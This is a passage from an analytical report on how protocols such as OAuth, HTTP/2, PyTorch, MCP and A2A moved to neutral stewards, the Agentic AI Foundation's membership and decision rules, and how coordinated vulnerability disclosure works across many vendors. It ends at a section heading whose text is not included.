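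Hammer also blamed a change in who took part. The working group began with many web developers, but they gradually left as the work dragged on, leaving companies that sold to large enterprises to shape the result. If he is right, the IETF was open to everyone but ended up serving those able to keep participating. A founding company would have had its own bias, but it might have kept an editor with a clear idea of the design.

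Hammer predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread widely and that major security failures would follow within a couple of years. It did spread widely, but the evidence for major security failures is mixed. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* describes an attack in which the researcher Egor Homakov obtained credentials for applications that a Facebook user had already authorised. The attack also needed a bug in Chrome, so OAuth wasn't solely responsible. Although the IETF now owned the specification, Homakov took the problem to Facebook because it was the biggest provider and its decisions mattered most.

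Moving to the IETF, a neutral body, gave OAuth a durable home, and the IETF group finished version 2.0 in October 2012, about three months after Hammer's post. It is doubtful that the move made OAuth safer. The earlier, informal group had produced a version with stronger protection against the misuse of stolen tokens, and the IETF gave that up for simplicity. In 2020 and 2023, the IETF published ways to tie a token to the software that requested it, but they are optional.

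### SPDY and HTTP/2

Google announced SPDY in November 2009 as a faster way to carry web pages. It could test new versions on a large scale without asking anyone, because it ran both a popular browser and some of the world's busiest websites. The IETF's HTTP working group used SPDY as the basis for its first draft of HTTP/2 in November 2012 and published the standard, RFC 7540, in May 2015. Google removed SPDY from Chrome in 2016. The handover was quicker than SSL's, perhaps because Google had already tested most of the design and was willing to abandon its own version.

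The working group also fixed a security flaw in SPDY, which compressed the headers of web requests. These headers often contain the cookies that keep people logged in. In 2012 researchers demonstrated an attack called CRIME, in which someone who could add text to a request and watch its compressed size could work out a cookie piece by piece, because a correct guess made the request slightly smaller. Browser makers turned the compression off. The working group then designed a replacement, HPACK, which forces an attacker to guess a whole header value at once. This is far harder when the value is long and random.

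The group was less decisive about encryption. SPDY in practice ran only over encrypted connections, but members couldn't agree to require encryption in HTTP/2, so the standard left it optional. The few companies whose browsers had most of the users then effectively required it by refusing to support HTTP/2 without encryption.

### Who contributed after Meta gave up PyTorch

Of the four transfers, PyTorch's is the closest to MCP's, although PyTorch is a library rather than a protocol. In September 2022, Meta handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. PyTorch was already open source, so the transfer changed only who controlled it. Meta promised to keep investing in the project in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022).

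Yue and Nagle tested how participation changed after the transfer. They collected every recorded code change, or *commit*, by 4,138 contributors between April 2020 and September 2023, and worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had told a few companies about the plan in advance. For each month, they recorded whether each contributor made at least one commit. They then compared the change in one group with the change in another that the transfer should have affected less.

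The rates below follow from their regression results.

| Contributors' affiliation | People | Active per month, before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

After the transfer, chip makers' participation nearly doubled, while that of application developers and cloud providers fell slightly. The rate for all outside companies together rose from 11.2% to 15.0%. The rise among chip makers is statistically significant, but the overall rise is not. Yue and Nagle report increases of 47.1% for chip makers and 25.7% for all outside companies, but they divide by the rate after the transfer. Measured against the earlier rate, as is usual, the overall increase is about 35%.

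ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have produced a similar pattern by making every chip maker more interested in AI. To check this, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a rival library that Google continued to control. The gap between chip makers and other companies widened by 9.8 percentage points more in PyTorch, so a general rise in interest in AI is unlikely to explain the result. Seats on the new foundation's board don't seem to explain it either, because chip makers without a seat at the start drove the increase. NVIDIA had a seat and contributed less than before. It was already the most regular outside contributor, and its chips were so popular that it had little reason to fear losing support.

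The evidence that Meta's participation declined is weaker than it first appears. Its employees became much more active during the transition and then returned to roughly their earlier rate. The decline is statistically significant if the data start in May 2020, but not if they start in April. The abstract of a September 2024 draft by Yue and Nagle called Meta's decrease "significant", while the April 2025 version calls it "small". The two changes largely offset each other, and the project gained very little sustained participation overall. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, but the foundation had no role in the study and the result does not favor it.

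Meta also gave up more formal control of PyTorch than practical control. The new board dealt with business matters and left the technical maintainers in place. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes, because the public copy of the code mirrored one inside the company.

Yue and Nagle didn't measure vulnerabilities or how long they took to fix. Much of the chip makers' new work made PyTorch run better on their own hardware, rather than finding flaws in shared code. Yue and Nagle's results are still relevant to the worry that nobody will replace a founder's investment in security. Across the 123 areas of the code they could compare, outside companies tended to cut back where Meta did, with about 24 fewer commits for every 100 fewer from Meta. An unusual number of experienced Meta contributors also made their last commit shortly before the announcement.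 If a flaw turned up in code they had written, the foundation might have trouble finding anyone who understood it well enough to fix it quickly.

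## Who decides what in the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A?

When Anthropic handed over MCP on 9 December 2025, it divided control in much the same way as Meta had with PyTorch. A board of member companies took over the business decisions, and the engineers who already ran the protocol kept the technical ones. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which now hosts MCP, is a *directed fund*, which companies pay into for a stated purpose. A board made up mostly of the largest payers decides how to spend the money. The Linux Foundation provides the legal and operational structure without setting the technical direction, according to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*.

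The AAIF began with MCP and two other projects: goose, an AI agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. The foundation had ten projects by October 2026, when it announced new ones from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

### Members, fees and seats

Fewer than 40 organisations belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) at its launch, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By 22 October 2026, the foundation counted 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A member's powers depend largely on how much it pays.

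| Tier | Fee for Linux Foundation members | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight at most) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for whoever fills a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | No vote and no board seat, but can take part in community work |

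The eight founding Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) are Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AAIF's price list marks the Platinum tier as unavailable, so no other company can currently buy a guaranteed seat. Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more to join the AAIF than existing Linux Foundation members do. The AAIF Charter governs what each tier receives, and the AAIF can change the benefits at any time.

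Board seats are not closely proportional to membership fees. David Nalley of Amazon, who chairs the board, named 18 new Gold members in February 2026, and seven more joined in the quarter to October. At list prices, those 25 companies pay $5 million in total, while the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million. But in July the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed only one Gold representative, Zhong Wu of Shopify. The other seven people listed, including the treasurer, who works for Google, came from Platinum members. Block had nobody on the list, perhaps because its seat was vacant.

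The board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. It also appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). In July 2026, the committee's chair was from Anthropic and its co-chair was from Microsoft. The committee reviews projects that apply to join the foundation, and it meets every two weeks in recorded sessions that anyone can watch. A project needs votes from a majority of the whole committee (five of eight members) and then the board's approval, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants. The people behind the project don't have to be members of the foundation.

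Seven working groups, open to all membership tiers, prepare proposals for the board and the committee on subjects such as identity, observability and commerce. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*, in May 2026 Alexander Frazer of Runlayer chaired the security and privacy group, with Junjie Bu of Google as co-chair. The group's published task is to set a benchmark for secure agents, including best practices and adversarial testing methods. It does not include receiving or coordinating vulnerability reports. Members that pay less have more influence in the working groups than elsewhere in the foundation. None of the seven chairs worked for a Platinum member, though two of the co-chairs did.

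### How MCP changes its specification

The board has no authority over the projects' technical work. When MCP joined the foundation, the MCP project announced that projects would keep "full autonomy" over their technical direction and daily operations. This seems to be normal for the Linux Foundation, whose agreement for members of another directed fund also leaves technical oversight to each project's own charter.

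The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules define four main ranks. Contributors suggest changes and write code. Maintainers each look after one area, such as an SDK, and make the decisions there. Core maintainers steer the specification and can veto a maintainer's decision by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The project calls the leads "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title common in open source. It expects them to explain their reasoning publicly.

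Anyone can propose a change to the specification by writing a *Specification Enhancement Proposal* (SEP). Under the process that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025, the author posts the proposal as an issue on GitHub, looks for a maintainer to sponsor it, and revises it with the sponsor and the community. MCP has working groups, separate from the foundation's, whose leaders can close proposals that don't fit the roadmap. According to the Model Context Protocol template for working group charters, the leaders must record a reason, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. An accepted proposal becomes final only after someone has implemented it.

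In the file-store example, the assistant identified itself to an unfamiliar authorization server by giving a web address, a method that came from one such proposal, SEP-991. Public debate suits design problems like that much better than undisclosed flaws, because attackers would learn where to look from a public proposal to fix a flaw.

In early December 2026 the core group had eight people, including the two leads:

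- **Leads:** David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic.
- **Other core maintainers:** Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Clare Liguori of Amazon, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Kurtis Van Gent of Google.

Anthropic therefore employs half of the group and both of the people who can overrule it. Other companies have gained representation since the transfer. McCaffrey and Van Gent joined in January, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026). In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that it had added Liguori and promoted Delimarsky from core to lead maintainer. Delimarsky is an expert who co-wrote the authorization specification and co-leads MCP's Security Interest Group. One of the two people with the final say on an authorization flaw therefore helped design the rules that might contain it.

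The rules for changing this arrangement also favour the leads. Four days before the donation, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed that only lead maintainers could put forward amendments to MCP's governance, and that two-thirds of the core maintainers would have to approve them after at least five days for comment. Soria Parra also sponsored the proposal, which the project adopted. If the leads vote along with the rest of the core group, an amendment needs six votes out of eight, so Anthropic's four employees can block an amendment but can't pass one alone. However, the leads could weaken this check by first replacing core maintainers who disagreed.

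When one lead leaves, the other appoints a successor. The core maintainers choose a new lead only if none remains. Soria Parra considered open elections but rejected them because they could be disruptive and slow. That worry is reasonable during a security emergency, but a project could hold elections at other times.

To amend their own rules, the maintainers also need approval from LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that MCP is legally part of. That approval power does not let LF Projects order a change to the specification.

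### Why A2A works differently

A2A had left Google's sole control long before it joined the AAIF. Google launched it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June, as announced in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025). A competing protocol from IBM merged into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) announced A2A's move from the Linux Foundation's wider portfolio into the AAIF. The move put A2A alongside the AAIF's other projects and under its board, but the Linux Foundation remained the parent organisation.

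A Technical Steering Committee makes decisions for Agent2Agent (A2A). In March 2026, according to A2A's governance document, the committee had eight seats, one each for Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Each company appoints an employee to its seat and can replace that person at any time. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes, with one vote per seat. Four members make a quorum, and most decisions need only a majority of those present, so three companies could carry a vote if only four members attended. An electronic vote held without a meeting needs five votes to pass. The committee is also responsible for A2A's policy on reporting security issues.

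MCP gives its governance roles to individuals rather than companies. The reasons in the original Model Context Protocol governance proposal include preventing "capture by any single organization" and keeping continuity when people change employers. But MCP doesn't limit how many core maintainers can work for the same company, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps their vote. A2A gives its seats to companies, which protects better against control by a single company because Google has one vote in eight and no veto.

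Anthropic and OpenAI have no seat on the A2A committee, and neither does any company that only uses A2A. The first member companies got their seats because they were involved at the start. The governance document calls this the "startup phase" and requires the committee to choose a permanent arrangement, possibly with elections. The new arrangement is due to take effect in December 2026, 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date.

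### Sandbox, Growth and Impact

A2A entered the AAIF as a *Growth* project. At the time the foundation had only two phases for active projects, Growth and Impact, and both required wide use. In *Catch Them Early*, Manik Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, explained on 1 September why it had added a lower phase. He wrote that the foundation had copied its entry test from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, which started in 2015 with software that was already mature. Agentic AI was only about two years old, so the test mostly admitted projects that had already succeeded.

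To enter the *Sandbox* phase, a project now needs a working implementation, a named, active maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a credible argument that it should exist. It gets standard infrastructure, but no funding, marketing or scanning. The foundation checks on it after six months. If it hasn't applied for Growth within twelve months, the Technical Committee opens a discussion about archiving it.

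To reach Growth, a project must meet three tests:

- At least two unaffiliated organisations use it in production.
- People from at least two organisations have contributed code over six months.
- A member of the Technical Committee sponsors its written growth plan, which must define what Impact would mean for that project.

*Impact* is for projects in wide use. Surtani admits that the two-organisation test and the twelve-month limit are judgement calls.

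None of the tests Surtani describes requires a vulnerability disclosure policy or a named security contact. The Sandbox phase requires a named maintainer, so someone who finds a vulnerability has a person to contact, but that maintainer may have no private way to receive a report and no plan for handling it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* calls for "clear governance and security practices" without defining them. Accepted projects then go through onboarding to meet Linux Foundation standards, which might fill part of the gap.

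LF Energy, a Linux Foundation group that hosts software for the power industry, has a more definite rule that projects must earn a badge from the Open Source Security Foundation before leaving LF Energy's sandbox. The badge has about 65 criteria, one of which is a vulnerability disclosure policy. The AAIF could copy this requirement with little effort. Surtani's argument for the Sandbox, that governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later, also applies to a disclosure policy, because a project that waits until its first serious vulnerability report will have to write its procedure during an embargo.

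### How neutral is the result?

The foundation defends its structure by arguing that many open-source projects are legally open but controlled in practice by one organisation, which it considers acceptable for a product but a liability for infrastructure. It also notes that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, and argues that such a coalition "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". MCP is a counterexample, since Anthropic's rivals have stayed with it even though two Anthropic employees can still veto any decision.

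Nalley credits MCP's move to the AAIF with making it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to develop MCP Apps together. MCP Apps, released on 26 January 2026, is MCP's first official extension and lets tools show interactive forms and charts inside a conversation. However, it came out less than seven weeks after the move and built on earlier work by OpenAI and a community project, so the two companies might well have cooperated without the move.

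The four bodies that matter most each had eight people or seats when last listed: the Governing Board and Technical Committee in July 2026, MCP's core group in December and A2A's committee in March.

| Company | Governing Board | Technical Committee | MCP core group | A2A committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (chair) | 4, including both leads | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 (chair) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
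| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bloomberg and Cloudflare | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopify | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

No company has a majority in any of the four bodies, and MCP's core group is the only one where one company has more than one seat. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are represented in all four. Business and technical decisions aren't fully separate, since OpenAI's Nick Cooper sits on the board and is also an MCP core maintainer.

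MCP's licence is the strongest evidence of its neutrality. New contributions to its code and specification normally come under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work. Contributors keep their copyright, so no company can withdraw the rights that other contributors have granted. A2A uses the same licence, so rivals could legally fork either protocol if its steward behaved badly enough.

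A fork of MCP would probably need a new name. A trademark's owner can decide who may call a product compatible, and without the familiar name, a fork has to persuade everyone to follow it. MCP follows the trademark policies of LF Projects, LLC. LF Edge, another Linux Foundation group, requires projects to transfer their names to that company, which holds them for the community's benefit. If MCP's name was transferred in the same way, Anthropic can no longer use it against a competitor.

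Membership fees pay for the foundation, but companies pay the maintainers' salaries, and Anthropic promised to keep investing in MCP and maintaining its core infrastructure. This support is useful, but it also means Anthropic would be hard to replace if its relationship with the project broke down. The obvious source of funds for MCP security staff who don't depend on any one vendor would be the foundation's budget, which the board controls.

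*MCP Just Changed Hands. Watch What Happens Next* (2026) objects that standards bodies serve their members, and that large software vendors have very different needs from the people who run MCP servers day to day. The price list partly supports this. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join for $10,000 or less, but that doesn't buy a vote for the board, and there is no tier for individual developers. The foundation's recruiting material also presents membership as a way to steer the technology. In *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) tells prospective members that they can "co-author technical standards" and help define the field.

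Organisations that use agents can have a voice in the foundation if they can pay for membership, which qualifies Gamba and colleagues' related complaint that user organisations have no formal standing. American Express, JPMorgan Chase and the Gates Foundation are Gold members, and someone from JPMorgan Chase co-chairs the working group on governance and risk. But they take part as individual members, with no seat reserved for users and no right to challenge a decision on users' behalf. Paying also doesn't secure a place in MCP's core group, which reserves none for companies. The maintainers have not changed, and they matter more than the paid seats in a dispute about the specification.

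The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free, and participants speak for themselves, at least formally. MCP's rules similarly give roles to individuals and let anyone propose a change. The IETF has much stricter rules for choosing its leaders. A nominating committee chooses area directors for two-year terms. The committee's voters are drawn at random from volunteers, and no more than two can have the same affiliation. MCP's core and lead maintainers have no term limits, and the leads choose the others. Participation in the IETF still takes time that employers usually pay for, which was part of Hammer's complaint about OAuth, so its openness doesn't remove corporate influence, though it does make it harder for one company to keep the final decision indefinitely.

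On paper, A2A is vendor-neutral, but MCP is only partly so. Anthropic has given up legal control of MCP, but its employees can still block any change to it and choose who votes on future changes. They may use these powers fairly, and the rules tell them to act as individuals. Still, if someone reports a flaw in the MCP specification, two Anthropic employees can reject the report, and the finder can't appeal to anyone above them. The AAIF's board could refuse to fund MCP, but its agreement with the project doesn't let it order a fix.

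## How does coordinated disclosure work when many vendors share a flaw?

If MCP's lead maintainers reject a report, the finder can still publish the flaw or take it to an outside coordinator. One of the oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a reporter owes nothing more to a vendor that has examined the report and declined to act. Like most rules of coordinated disclosure, this is a custom, and it depends largely on people expecting to deal with each other again.

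*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) sets out what CERT/CC learned from nearly thirty years of coordinating disclosures. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), concentrates on cases with several vendors. Two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw between those two steps. FIRST points out that both standards are mainly for vendors and concentrate on one finder dealing with one company. ISO/IEC TR 5895, a technical report on multi-party cases, followed in 2022.

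Householder and colleagues distinguish five roles. A *finder* discovers the flaw and a *reporter* tells the vendor, though one person often does both. A *vendor* makes or maintains a vulnerable product, a *deployer* has to install the fix, and a *coordinator* helps the others work together. In the file-store example, company A is a vendor because it makes the assistant. Company B is both a vendor and a deployer because it wrote and runs its server. Company C is a deployer if it bought its authorization server from a fourth company, D.

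Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the rules for exchanging one-time codes between assistants and authorization servers. Every product that follows those rules is vulnerable, including A's and D's.

### From a report to a list of vendors

The researcher first needs a private way to reach someone who can act. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends that vendors' websites carry a *security.txt* file, which gives a contact address and the reporting policy in a standard format. Vendors should reply within a fixed time, such as two or three business days, and keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

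In a survey that Householder and colleagues cite, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor, while only 15% expected a payment. To address this concern, CISA advises vendors to promise "safe harbor", meaning that they won't sue or support a prosecution if a researcher follows their disclosure policy in good faith.

The recipient then tries to reproduce the flaw. An attack that works on one product isn't enough to show that the specification is flawed, because the fault may lie in that product. If the same attack works on several assistants whose makers wrote their code independently, the fault is more likely to be in the specification. When the finder and the vendor disagree, FIRST suggests that a coordinator analyse the report. If the vendor stops replying, CERT/CC treats it as unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence, provided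 that an agreed publication date has passed. If no date was agreed, CERT/CC waits until six weeks after the vendor's last reply. The reporter may then publish, preferably sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

The next step is to find everyone else with the same flaw. Householder and colleagues' guide divides these cases by who has to write the fix. In a *vertical* supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor repairs the component and the others adopt the repair, as with a flaw in an MCP SDK. In a *horizontal* one, many vendors have made the same mistake separately, and each must write its own fix. Flaws in a specification are usually horizontal, and they spread widely because vendors test their products for compatibility with the specification. Such flaws are rare, but one in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, led to a 2002 case that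 was still the most complex CERT/CC had coordinated when the guide came out.

Copied code can also give many vendors the same flaw. CERT/CC found more than 23,000 Android apps that didn't properly check whom they were connecting to over an encrypted link, and had to deal with thousands of vendors. Its staff suspected that many developers had made the same errors by copying tutorials that switched off security checks to keep the lesson simple. Developers who start from the same sample code for an MCP server could also end up sharing its flaws.

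Nobody has a complete list of the companies that implement an open protocol, because they don't need permission to use it. Vendors may also fail to look for a flaw beyond their own products. FIRST's example is httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass requests to programs. People rediscovered it many times after 2001, but nobody looked widely for it in other software until attackers used it in 2016. When the affected vendors are unknown, CERT/CC considers publishing the flaw an important way to find them.

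### Whom to tell, and on what terms

CERT/CC usually tells the companies that must write a fix first, because everyone else has to wait for their fixes. Deployers and companies that only pass on someone else's fix can be told later. In the example, A and D would hear early, and C would normally hear on publication day. The protocol's steward also has to be among the first to hear, because A and D can't safely change how their products exchange codes until they know the corrected rule. If they change them sooner, the two products may stop working together.

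Communication becomes difficult as the group grows. *N* participants form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 50 participants form 1,225. If one of the 50 acts as coordinator and the others speak only to it, there are 49 conversations. CERT/CC has traditionally worked this way. Each vendor then hears only what it needs to, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck. For some large cases, CERT/CC instead used group calls and private mailing lists, which are faster but can make agreement harder. A specification flaw probably needs some group discussion because the vendors have to agree on one new rule. They can still tell the coordinator separately which of their products are vulnerable.

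The participants also have to agree on the embargo. CERT/CC regards an embargo without a binding contract as a courtesy that the reporter or coordinator extends to the vendor. The terms should cover the publication date, who may know about the flaw before then, and what would end the embargo early. Householder and colleagues don't recommend a standard length. They would allow more time if a vendor is making honest progress or the flaw is in critical infrastructure, and less if a vendor denies the problem or attackers have already found it. Researchers' plans also affect timing, and CERT/CC often sees more reports in the months before the big security conferences, where finders want to present their work.

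A vendor that insists on publishing quickly can disrupt coordinated disclosure for the others. CERT/CC lists three responses: shorten the embargo to suit that vendor, notify it later so that it finishes at the same time as the others, or not tell it before publication. The last is nearly always the worst, because that vendor's customers have no protection when the flaw becomes public.

Householder and colleagues compare the temptation to publish early with a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is. Players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, and a vendor that keeps publishing early will probably be told about fewer flaws in future. That prospect should deter a company that expects to take part in many cases. It is less likely to deter a start-up with one MCP server, or a company whose product is so widely used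 that nobody could responsibly leave it out of a disclosure.

### Fixes, identifiers and publication day

Many MCP products are open source, so the public can normally see each change to their code. A fix made in the usual way would reveal the flaw before users could install it. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore tells maintainers to arrange a private place to develop patches before they need one, find a contact who can assign CVE identifiers, and draw up an embargo list of people to notify early.

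When vendors share a flaw, one vendor's fix can expose the others' customers, because an attacker who compares the old and new versions of A's assistant may learn how to attack the other vendors' products. FIRST warns vendors about this and wants them to release security fixes separately from new features where possible, so that users have less reason to delay installing them. CISA recommends letting the researcher check the fix, and looking for other flaws of the same kind while fixing the first.

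FIRST recommends that vendors use one CVE identifier for the same flaw in the same unmodified code. When vendors write their own code with the same flaw, it may get several identifiers, and the httpoxy flaw got 14. A missing identifier can also delay repairs. In June 2015 the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, fixed a bug that they didn't recognise as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that picked out only the fixes with CVE identifiers remained vulnerable for those eleven months, while those that had adopted the whole new release were safe.

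On the agreed day the vendors publish their fixes and advisories together, and the coordinator may publish its own advisory. Opinions differ on whether to warn the public beforehand. FIRST describes a short preliminary notice as a compromise when there are so many vendors that secrecy is difficult. The notice can give the product's name, the worst that could happen and the date of the full advisory. In 2016, OpenSSL gave users and vendors five days' notice of an important release. But Householder and colleagues advise "Don't tease", because skilled people can often find a flaw once they know which feature contains it. The two positions are compatible if the notice is vague enough. OpenSSL is a large library, so naming it revealed little about where the flaw was. A notice about "how MCP clients handle one-time codes" would narrow attackers' search to a few pages of the specification.

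A misaddressed email or a careless remark at a conference can break an embargo. CERT/CC advises that after a leak the embargo no longer serves its purpose, and everyone should be ready to publish whatever guidance they have at once. The same applies when there is evidence of attacks. Even a statement that a vendor is working on the problem can help deployers decide what to do. It therefore makes sense to draft an advisory early in the embargo and include any temporary precautions, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. A second, independent report of the same flaw is less urgent, but CERT/CC would consider publishing earlier because the flaw is evidently not that hard to find.

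CERT/CC doesn't recommend punishing leakers, though others may choose not to work with them again. FIRST suggests that groups that share vulnerability reports could expel leakers. The threat of expulsion may make members more careful, but it also gives a company that leaks by accident a reason to hide its mistake when the others need to know quickly.

### How CERT/CC tells skill from luck

A disclosure that ends without an attack may have been well run, or the attackers may not have been looking. To separate the two, CERT/CC built a model around six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines:

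- **V:** the vendor learns of the flaw.
- **F:** the vendor has a fix ready.
- **D:** deployers have installed the fix.
- **P:** the public learns of the flaw.
- **X:** someone publishes an *exploit*, a method of attack in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- **A:** someone observes an attack that uses the flaw.

A *history* is an order in which all six events happen. Six events can come in 6! = 720 orders, but most of these make no sense. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* applies three rules:

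1. The vendor must know of a flaw before it has a fix, and must have a fix before anyone can install it.
2. If the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterwards.
3. If someone publishes an exploit before the public knows of the flaw, the public learns of it immediately afterwards.

The first rule allows only one of the six possible orders of V, F and D, which leaves 120 histories. The other two rules reduce that number to 70. Splitting the histories by how the news spreads gives the same total.

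| How the news spreads | Histories |
|---|---|
| The vendor knows first, then the public, and an exploit appears later | 36 |
| The public knows first and the vendor immediately afterwards, and an exploit appears later | 15 |
| The vendor knows first, and the public learns from an exploit | 15 |
| The public and the vendor both learn from an exploit | 4 |
| **Total** | **70** |

Without attacks, V must come first, F must come before D, and P must come before X, which allows six arrangements. An attack can go in any of six places in each arrangement, making the 36.

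CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks the histories by 12 preferences, for example that a fix should be ready before the public learns of the flaw. The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, meets all 12, while the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, meets none because the attack comes first and the vendor only learns of the flaw from a published exploit. CERT/CC would rather see an exploit published before attacks than after them, reasoning that attackers have a greater advantage when only they know the method, though it isn't recommending that people publish exploits.

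The baseline for luck assumes that, at each point, every event the rules allow is equally likely to come next. The best history then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, or 0.26%. The worst has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 8.3%, because once the exploit is public, the rules fix the order of the remaining events. Chance alone would produce the worst history 32 times as often as the best.

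Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, compare how often real disclosures meet each preference with how often chance would. If *o* is the observed rate and *b* is the baseline, then

skill = (*o* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A score of 0 means the results are no better than luck, and 1 means every case met the preference. By chance alone, one case in nine would have a fix ready before the public knew about the flaw. V first has to come before both P and X, which has a probability of one third, and then F has to come before both, which also has a probability of one third. If a vendor had a fix ready before the public knew in 80% of cases, its score would be (0.80 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.78. Householder and Spring applied the measure to several sets of historical records and found evidence of considerable skill.

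The baseline is easy to beat, though. It assumes that every allowed event is equally likely to come next, which has no basis in how real attackers and vendors behave. A vendor that finds most of its own flaws also starts with an advantage that has little to do with coordination. The scores are probably more useful for comparing similar vendors, or one vendor before and after it changes its procedures. The model also ignores how much time passes between events, as CERT/CC acknowledges, so a fix ready an hour before the public learns of the flaw counts the same as one ready a month before.

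The best history may also not be achievable for some products. B can repair its own online server before anyone announces the flaw, but users who install software themselves usually have to hear about a fix before they install it. A might avoid this problem with automatic updates. It could also include the fix in a routine release without mentioning it, but CISA advises against silent fixes, and users are less likely to install an update if they don't know it matters.

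CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* explains that each vendor in a case has its own vendor awareness (V), fix readiness (F) and fix deployment (D), while all vendors share public awareness (P), exploit publication (X) and observed attacks (A). A case with 50 vendors therefore has 153 events to track instead of six. CERT/CC's discussion of benchmarks treats coordination as good when it makes such a case behave as much as possible like one with a single vendor.

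### What Vultron adds

The guides are written for people, and each company follows them in its own way with its own software. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which CISA funded, proposes a common protocol that specifies the exact stages and messages for handling a case.

Each participant in Vultron keeps three records. The first tracks the report, which the participant receives, judges valid or invalid, accepts or defers, and closes. The second tracks the embargo, which one participant proposes and the others accept, reject or revise until it ends. The third tracks the six events of the CERT/CC model. When a record changes, the participant sends the other participants a standard message.

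In the example, A might have accepted the report while D was still checking it. The coordinator could propose a 60-day embargo, and D could ask for 90 days. If someone then published an exploit, they would all get a message that the embargo was over. With 50 vendors, the main benefit is that nobody has to work out from hundreds of emails who has agreed to what. The coordinator can also get a company to agree to the embargo before sending it the details of the flaw.

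Vultron doesn't compel anyone to cooperate, and participants can leave an embargo. Householder also acknowledges that managing an embargo does not by itself make the vendors publish at the same moment. Vultron's 2022 version was 0.4.0, and Householder did not promise that later versions would be compatible with it.

### Why large embargoes fail

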